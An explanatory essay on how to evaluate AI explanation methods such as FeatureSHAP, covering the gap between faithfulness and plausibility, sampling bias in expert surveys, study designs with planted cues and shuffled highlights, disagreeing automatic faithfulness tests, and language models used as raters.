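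Some of these reasons draw on machine-learning expertise. One participant doubted that a gradient, which measures the effect of tiny changes to the input, would hold "anywhere other than very locally". This is a sensible reason to expect one method to be less faithful than another for larger changes. Preferring a more recent paper is a much weaker reason, and choosing the explanation that fits your intuition means judging plausibility rather than faithfulness.

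The participants couldn't test the model during the study, but few mentioned doing so at work either. Of the 14 who encountered disagreements in their jobs, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way to decide, and two suggested using a measure such as faithfulness. The paper's summary reports that 86% of responses showed arbitrary rules or no method, but that figure refers to 12 of these 14 people.

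A method's reputation can also affect which explanation people choose. When explanations disagreed, participants chose the version of SHAP 66.7% of the time it was an option, and the least popular method only 7% of the time. One data scientist in Kaur and colleagues' study reasoned that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". If survey respondents know which method produced an explanation, their ratings may partly reflect what they have heard about the method.

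### Are experts harder to please?

Direct comparisons suggest that experts are sometimes more critical, but the pattern isn't consistent. In *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026), novices gave higher ratings than experts on the Explanation Satisfaction Scale, though the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.082). Experts more often found the explanations incomplete or lacking in detail.

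In *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026), researchers added explanations written by a language model to charts about other AI models. The explanations raised trust more among people who used AI often, but less among people who had experience with explanation tools. A survey that reports only that its respondents had "AI experience" may therefore combine groups whose ratings differ.

Knowing about AI doesn't necessarily prevent misplaced trust. *Explainability Pitfalls* (2021) describes a study in which people watched robots explain their actions, in one case with bare numbers. People with and without a background in AI both trusted the numbers too much. People without an AI background took numbers they couldn't understand as a sign of intelligence, while people with one expected the numbers to be useful later.

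These comparisons concern trust and satisfaction, not the ability to recognise a faithful explanation. Levy and colleagues tested something close to that ability and found that experience with AI didn't make people better at identifying which sentence had influenced a model.

The people who will use an explanation are the best judges of its usefulness. *What is Interpretable?* (2018) asked 14 doctors how confident they were in a medical decision-support system, and asked 30 computer scientists to predict an average doctor's answer. The predictions differed from the doctors' ratings. A researcher who rates an explanation as useful to developers is making the same kind of prediction, unless the researcher would also use it.

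### Who ends up in the sample

Surveys can also mislead because of how researchers find respondents. *Sampling in Software Engineering Research* (Baltes and Ralph, 2020) describes convenience sampling, in which researchers study whoever is easy to reach. This is quick and cheap, but those people may differ from the people the researchers want to learn about. The FeatureSHAP respondents, for example, came from the researchers' own academic network and were mostly students.

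Like Vitale and colleagues, *ExCritique* (2026) called such a group "practitioners". It tested whether a tool could help people evaluate explanations, and 12 of its 16 participants were PhD students. They had industry experience, so the label was reasonable, but readers can't tell from the label alone how much professional work the participants have done. This matters most for questions about usefulness, because a student may read a function as well as a professional does but may never have had to maintain the code after accepting it.

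People in the researchers' network may also have similar training and similar ideas about what makes a good explanation. Those who know the researchers may want to be kind. Even strangers can often guess what the researchers hope to hear, particularly if every explanation comes from one new method and the questions ask how much it helped. Psychologists call such cues demand characteristics. Nobody has measured how much these cues affected the FeatureSHAP ratings, but they would probably have raised them.

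Small samples also make estimates of developers' opinions imprecise. Suppose researchers choose 37 developers at random and 26 of them (70%) approve of a highlight. The true share among all developers could plausibly be between about 54% and 83%. With 3,700 developers and the same result, the range would shrink to about 69–72%. Both ranges assume random selection. If the researchers surveyed 3,700 friendly colleagues instead, they would get a precise estimate for that group, but it might not hold for developers in general.

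Researchers still have good reasons to use such samples. Few people can read a Python function and judge a summary of it, and those who can are often busy. Random selection also requires a complete list of the population, and none exists for software developers. A random sample of the public would be worse, since most people couldn't understand the material and would never use the explanations. Baltes and Ralph want more representative samples in software engineering, but they argue that not every study needs a representative sample and that researchers are often too quick to dismiss samples that aren't random.

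How much the sample matters depends on the claim. If friendly respondents add half a point to every rating, the average will be too high, but a comparison between two methods can still be fair as long as respondents don't know which one their colleagues built. One developer who misreads the shading is enough to show that developers can misread it, however the researchers recruited that person.

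## Which study designs can test faithfulness and usefulness better?

A more representative group of developers could not have settled whether FeatureSHAP's highlights were faithful, because nobody knew the right answer for any of the six. To check ratings of faithfulness, researchers need explanations they already know to be faithful or unfaithful. They also need to check ratings of usefulness against whether the explanations improve people's performance on a task.

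### Crossing faithfulness with plausibility

Researchers have to vary faithfulness and plausibility separately, even when they know which explanations are faithful. If the faithful explanations also look better, respondents could give the right ratings by judging appearances. *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (2022) explains that the two can be separated because the same explanation may be faithful to one system and unfaithful to another that decides differently, while remaining equally plausible.

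Suppose researchers train two versions of a coding model. Version A leaves out the check for empty lists when a prompt contains the word "short", and version B leaves it out when a prompt contains a ticket number. A developer types "Ticket 4172. Write a short function that returns the average of a list of numbers", and both versions write the same function, which crashes if the list is empty. The researchers then highlight the prompt in two ways to explain the missing check. One highlight marks "short", which most developers would find believable, and the other marks the ticket number, which would look like a mistake.

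| | "Short" highlighted (plausible) | Ticket number highlighted (implausible) |
|---|---|---|
| Version A, which relies on "short" | Faithful | Unfaithful |
| Version B, which relies on the ticket number | Unfaithful | Faithful |

Respondents use a 1-to-5 scale to rate how well each highlight shows what the model relied on. The table gives invented average ratings for two possible outcomes.

| Highlight | If ratings follow faithfulness | If ratings follow plausibility |
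|---|---|---|
| Faithful and plausible | 4.3 | 4.3 |
| Faithful but implausible | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| Unfaithful but plausible | 2.3 | 4.1 |
| Unfaithful and implausible | 2.0 | 2.0 |

The effect of faithfulness is the average rating for the two faithful highlights minus the average rating for the two unfaithful ones. The effect of plausibility is calculated the same way. If ratings depend mainly on faithfulness, the effect of faithfulness is 4.15 − 2.15 = 2.0 points and the effect of plausibility is 0.3. If ratings depend mainly on plausibility, the effect of faithfulness is 0.2 and the effect of plausibility is 2.1.

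The two outcomes differ only in the middle two rows, so you need those rows to tell which property people were judging. A survey that used only faithful, plausible highlights would average 4.3 in both outcomes. Adding random highlights for comparison wouldn't help, because these are usually both unfaithful and implausible, and the averages would be 4.3 and 2.0 either way.

Real results might fall between these extremes. People may check a highlight only when it looks odd. They might then give unfaithful highlights an average of 4.2 when they are plausible and 2.0 when they aren't, and faithful highlights 4.3 when plausible and 3.8 when not. The average effect of faithfulness would be almost a full point, but nearly all of it would come from the odd-looking highlights. Among plausible highlights, where a mistake does the most harm, the effect would be 0.1. Researchers should therefore report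 all four averages, or preferably the distribution of answers in each condition.

With this design, respondents also need to see some evidence of how the model behaves. For this prompt, versions A and B produce the same function, and each of the two highlights looks the same for both versions. Someone who sees only the prompt, the function and the highlight cannot tell which version wrote the code, so their ratings can differ between versions only by chance. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), participants could edit a review and immediately see the model's new prediction, its confidence and the new highlights. They later predicted the model's output without any highlights.

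Several experiments have used only the top and bottom rows. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust in AI*, Papenmeier, Englebienne and Seifert (2019) recruited 327 people to classify tweets as offensive or inoffensive with the help of a classifier that was right 97%, 76% or 3% of the time. Some participants saw highlights on the four words in each tweet that had most influenced the classifier, some saw highlights on four random words, and others saw no highlights. With the 76% classifier, random highlights lowered trust and faithful ones didn't. With the 97% classifier, both kinds lowered trust. Random words tend to look like nonsense, so participants may have trusted the 76% classifier less because the random highlights were implausible rather than because they were unfaithful.

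### Explanations whose faithfulness is known

Researchers can create known cases by planting a cue, as in the ticket example. They train a model on data in which an irrelevant detail predicts the answer, then remove the detail from new inputs to confirm that the model depends on it. This check is necessary because a model may ignore the cue or combine it with other information.

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), participants played quality testers at a company selling models that recognise animals. They saw pictures of dogs with a model's predictions and highlights, and rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The model was either sound or deliberately faulty. The rating has a right answer, since a tester should not recommend a faulty model. But participants could also have noticed a fault from the predictions alone.

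*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) used a similar rating with 200 people and told only one group that the model might rely on an irrelevant signal. Comparing the groups helps explain why people miss the signal. If only the warned group notices it, the highlights must have shown it, but people had to know what to look for. Developers who review generated code usually get no such warning.

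Researchers can also write the model themselves, as Nofshin and colleagues did for their imaginary aliens. *ALMANACS* (Mills, Su and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark of how well explanations help to predict a model's answers, tested its own method on a simple formula with known weights. When GPT-4 predicted the formula's answers to new questions, its error was 0.54 without an explanation, 0.30 with a vague but correct description and 0.16 with the actual weights. This check matters because explanations can seem unhelpful when the task is too hard or too easy. If people do no better even with a correct and complete explanation, the task needs changing.

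Researchers can make an unfaithful highlight by shuffling a faithful one's scores among the parts of the input. The number of dark and pale parts stays the same, so the highlight still looks like the method's usual output. But with eight parts, a random shuffle leaves the darkest score in place one time in eight.

Papenmeier and colleagues tested their random highlights by giving each classifier only the highlighted words. With the influential words, the classifier repeated its original prediction 97 to 100% of the time, depending on the classifier. With random words, it still did so 72 to 77% of the time, while guessing would give 50%. Random highlights can therefore contain a good deal of information about the model, so researchers should test each shuffled highlight before calling it unfaithful.

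Another method is to use an explanation borrowed from a different input or model as a placebo. In *Bounded logit attention* (2021), 62 volunteers compared the real highlight for a picture with one made for another, randomly chosen picture. They chose the real one 79% of the time and the borrowed one 6% of the time. People can recognise some placebo explanations, but these volunteers probably did so by noticing that the borrowed highlight covered the wrong part of the picture, which is a judgment of plausibility.

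People may pay less attention to highlights when they have something else to do. In *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (2020), participants estimated ages from photographs with the help of a model's prediction. They saw real highlights, highlights from another model that had learned irrelevant patterns, or random highlights that marked the background. The kind of highlight made no significant difference to their accuracy, their trust or their understanding of the model. *Challenging common interpretability assumptions in feature attribution explanations* (Dinu, Bigham and Kolter, 2020) reports a large experiment that also included a placebo explanation. Real feature attributions helped people only marginally and sometimes led to worse decisions.

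### A new version of the 37-person survey

The FeatureSHAP survey would need two parts, one to test whether people can judge faithfulness and another to test whether the highlights help them.

| | Original survey | Redesigned survey |
|---|---|---|
| Highlights | Six, all from FeatureSHAP | Four kinds for each of 48 prompts, with 16 prompts per person |
| Evidence about the model | One output per highlight | Ten other prompts and the functions the same model wrote for them |
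| Faithfulness question | Do you agree that the most strongly highlighted parts are the most important? | How much of what the model relied on does the highlighting show? (None, some, most, all, I can't tell) |
| Usefulness question | How much did the highlighting help? | Did the highlighting make the task easier or harder, or neither? |
| Performance task | None | Repair a prompt by deleting one part |
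| Comparison | None | Shuffled highlights and no highlights |
| People | 37 | About 200 |

Respondents should do the performance task first, before they learn anything else about the model. Each person gets 12 prompts, each with a planted cue that made the model leave a function unfinished. They delete the part of the prompt they think is responsible, and the researchers run the model on the shortened prompt to see whether it now writes a working function. One group sees FeatureSHAP's highlights, another sees shuffled highlights, and a third sees none. The cue has to change much of the function, because FeatureSHAP's scores would barely reflect a missing check.

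This task suits FeatureSHAP because Vitale and colleagues hope developers will use the highlights to improve their prompts. The task is narrower than reviewing code, so researchers might also ask people to accept or reject functions. They should then report separately how many faulty functions people caught and how many good ones they rejected, so that being more suspicious of all functions doesn't look like an improvement.

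Respondents rate usefulness after the last prompt but before they learn their results, so that knowing their results can't influence the rating. If respondents with real highlights repair more prompts than those with shuffled highlights, but both groups give similar ratings, the ratings are a poor measure of usefulness.

In the second part, everyone rates highlights in the four conditions. The researchers use several pairs of models like versions A and B, with different cues, so that people can't learn one cue and look for it each time. Each person sees four prompts per condition, with no repeats. Before each highlight appears, they choose the part of the prompt they think is responsible, which shows what they would have believed without the highlight.

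The number of people depends on how small an effect the researchers want to detect. Suppose they care about an effect of faithfulness of at least 0.3 points. For an 80% chance of a statistically significant result, the effect has to be about 2.8 times its standard error, a measure of how much the estimate would vary if they repeated the study. Both people and prompts contribute to the standard error:

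(standard error)² = 0.5 / number of people + 0.25 / number of prompts

Here 0.5 and 0.25 are guesses at how much the effect varies between people (including the noise in their ratings) and between prompts. The researchers could replace them with estimates from a pilot study. The target is (0.3 / 2.8)², or about 0.0115. With 48 prompts, they need about 80 people. With six prompts, the second term alone is 0.042, which exceeds the target, so no number of people would be enough. Under the same assumptions, the original 37 respondents could have detected an effect of about 0.4 points if their ratings had covered 48 prompts.

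The performance task needs more people because it compares separate groups. If individual success rates vary with a standard deviation of about 21 percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference between two groups takes about 68 people in each, or just over 200 across all three groups. A study with 37 people split into three groups could detect only differences of about 24 points or more. Researchers who can't afford to recruit 200 developers could still run the second part with 80.

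Simulations can help researchers decide which comparisons are worth testing with people. Before recruiting anyone, Nofshin and colleagues trained simple decision trees to do the study's tasks with each kind of explanation. The trees predicted 17 differences between the kinds. Of these, 7 were significant among all participants, and 13 were significant among the better-performing half of each group. None was significant in the opposite direction. Some of the predicted differences that weren't significant may still be real, since a typical group had only ten people.

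Even the redesigned survey would measure FeatureSHAP's faithfulness only indirectly. Its four conditions test the respondents, because the researchers already know which highlights are faithful. The researchers could test FeatureSHAP without a survey by running it on the models with planted cues and counting how often it gives the cue the darkest highlight.

### Can automatic tests replace ratings of faithfulness?

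In *Faithful and Plausible Natural Language Explanations for Image Classification* (2024), people rated how convincing and insightful written explanations were, while the researchers tested faithfulness separately by intervening on the model and measuring how its predictions changed. They warn in a footnote that the question about understanding the decision process measures the reader's subjective opinion, not faithfulness.

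For faithfulness, a test on the model is better evidence than a rating from someone who can't see what the model does. But researchers still have to choose a test, and Shanklin and colleagues prove that three common tests can each score a different explanation of the same output highest.

In their example, a model gives an input with four parts a score of 20. Deleting part 1 lowers the score by 12, part 2 by 3, part 3 by 2, and part 4 by 1. Three explanations, here called X, Y and Z, assign different amounts of influence to the parts.

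| Explanation | Influence given to parts 1, 2, 3, 4 | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| Y | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| Z | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Infidelity is the average squared difference between the influence an explanation assigns to each part and the actual fall in the score when only that part is removed. X matches these falls exactly, so its infidelity is 0. The other two tests, sufficiency and comprehensiveness, use only an explanation's top two parts. For X, these are parts 1 and 2, which alone produce a score of 1, so its sufficiency score is 20 − 1 = 19, the worst of the three. For Z, they are parts 3 and 4. Deleting both leaves parts 1 and 2 and a score of 1, which gives Z the best comprehensiveness score.

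The tests disagree because the parts of the input interact. Part 1 matters a great deal when the rest of the input is present, but it has almost no effect when only part 2 is. Each test measures something different about the model, and all three results are correct.

Shanklin and colleagues describe such tests with three components. The comparison is the set of altered inputs that researchers give the model. The assessment rule determines what counts as a good response to each input. The aggregation combines the assessments into a single number.

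| Test | Comparison | Assessment rule | Aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Delete one part at a time | The predicted fall in the score should match the actual fall | Average |
| Sufficiency | Keep only the top parts | The score should stay high | None needed with one comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | Delete the top parts | The score should fall a lot | None needed with one comparison |

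Aggregation can also change the result. Suppose an explanation gives every part exactly half its true influence (6, 1.5, 1 and 0.5 in the example). Its average squared error is about 9.9, but the correlation between its figures and the actual falls in the score is 1. This explanation would satisfy a developer who wants to know which part matters most, but not someone who needs to know how far the score will fall.

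Researchers therefore have to justify a test by what people will use the explanation for. Shanklin and colleagues discuss the notices that US lenders must send to people they turn down for credit, giving the main reasons. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, though neither adds anything alone, while late payments add 3 and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. Shapley values assign 2 to each of the first two factors, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and inquiries. Yet correcting either unlisted problem would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed one. The notice is accurate about each factor's share of responsibility for the score, but it is a poor guide to what the applicant should fix first.

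FeatureSHAP also uses Shapley values, so its highlights could mislead a developer who wants to repair a prompt with one change. Deleting one part at a time is a better test for that purpose. Sufficiency would be a bad test even for the planted ticket number. The number caused the fault but would fail the test, because a model that receives only "Ticket 4172" has no function to write.

Researchers should not judge human ratings against a single test as if it were the truth. If a rating disagrees with comprehensiveness, the respondent may have been thinking about sufficiency. Researchers can reduce this problem by telling respondents exactly what a highlight is meant to show, for example that deleting the darkest part would change the code most, and then testing whether that is true. If several tests fit the purpose, they should report all the results. An explanation that does well on every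 test is a safer choice than one that does best on only one, and Sun concludes that no single measure is sufficient for all tasks.

Researchers choose which claim about an explanation to test, but the model's behaviour determines whether that claim is true. If a developer deletes the part of the prompt that FeatureSHAP shades darkest and the model's output doesn't change, the highlight has failed as a guide to repairing the prompt, whatever its score on another test.

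### Language models as raters

Researchers increasingly ask language models to rate explanations because models are quicker and cheaper than people. Lukassen and colleagues list known biases in these ratings: language models may favour an answer because of its position, because it is longer, or because it came from their own family of models. They limited the length of their explanations and had two models each judge explanations written by both. They also cite a 2024 study by Bona and colleagues, which found that language models reached the same conclusions as people about broad qualities of explanations but were weaker at checking numbers.

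In the 2025 revision of *ALMANACS*, Mills and colleagues compared GPT-4 with ten people who each worked for 40 hours. Both predicted how a model would answer yes/no questions, with and without explanations of its earlier answers. Overall, no kind of explanation clearly improved the predictions of GPT-4 or the people. But on questions about hiring decisions, two kinds of explanation helped the people and made no difference to GPT-4. The overall agreement is weak evidence that GPT-4 can replace people in these tests, because two measures too insensitive to detect an effect would also agree. GPT-4 also predicted better than the people on almost every topic, so it may have needed the explanations less.

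These experiments used models that are now old, and newer ones may agree with people more closely. That would make them better substitutes for human raters of clarity or plausibility, but agreement can't show that a faithfulness rating is correct. In the invented outcome where ratings follow plausibility, a language model that gave the same four averages as the respondents would correlate perfectly with them, but its correlation with actual faithfulness would be about 0.1. Like the respondents, it would rate unfaithful but plausible highlights 4.1 out of 5.

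Instructions can push a language model to rate the input itself rather than how the explained model used it. Vitale and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score the parts of an input as an alternative to FeatureSHAP, and described it as a stand-in for a human annotator. They told it to give a high score to a part that is "more essential for understanding what the code does". That criterion concerns the code, not what GPT-4.1-nano relied on when it wrote its output.

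*Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024), however, reports a positive correlation between GPT-4o's plausibility ratings and a faithfulness measure based on interventions inside the models. The researchers urge caution because the sample was small. Larger models tended to do better on both measures, so the correlation may show only that more capable models write more convincing and more faithful explanations. It doesn't establish that a model's more convincing explanations are also its more faithful ones.

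A language model is more useful when it designs tests of explanations than when it gives opinions on them. In *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (2026), an evaluator model reads an explanation of how another model acts in a game-like world. It picks out claims about the other model's behaviour and writes five predictions, each with a change to the situation and the action that should follow. The result then depends on what the other model does. But the evaluator writes different predictions for each explanation, so an explanation that makes a few simple claims may get easier tests than one that describes a broad strategy. Testing every explanation on the same changed situations would make the comparison fairer, but some explanations might not cover all of them.

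### Deciding what an explanation is for

Choosing tests and raters is harder when researchers haven't said what their explanations are supposed to do. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is usually the case. They want the field to put less effort into new methods and more into four basic problems: defining what researchers mean by an explanation, stating which properties it must have, evaluating it for a specific purpose and group of users, and working out how people will act on it.

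Moshkovitz and colleagues used the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash to answer questions about 617 papers on explaining AI from three leading machine-learning conferences in 2023 and 2024. About 77% proposed a new method and 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness, but only 11% formally defined any goal for an explanation and only 11% included a study with users. If these figures are right, at least 45% claimed to evaluate faithfulness without formally defining what an explanation should achieve. The figures are approximate because the researchers checked only 25 of Gemini's answers and agreed with 88% of them.

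They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. To evaluate their explanations, 44% had compared them with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility, and only 12% had run a user study. Almost a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. Yet 76% said the explanations had helped moderately or significantly. That may well be true, but 44% said one difficulty was not knowing how to check an explanation's quality.

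One objection is that useful methods often come before theory, as they did in deep learning. Moshkovitz and colleagues reply that deep-learning researchers could track their progress by rising accuracy, while research on explanations has no comparably clear measure. The disagreement between faithfulness tests supports their reply, because a new method can score better on one test and worse on another.

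A definition of faithfulness doesn't ensure that a study measures it. Vitale and colleagues had one but measured agreement instead. A clear purpose for the highlights would have made the mismatch easier to notice. If a highlight is meant to help developers repair prompts, the obvious measure is how many prompts they repair.
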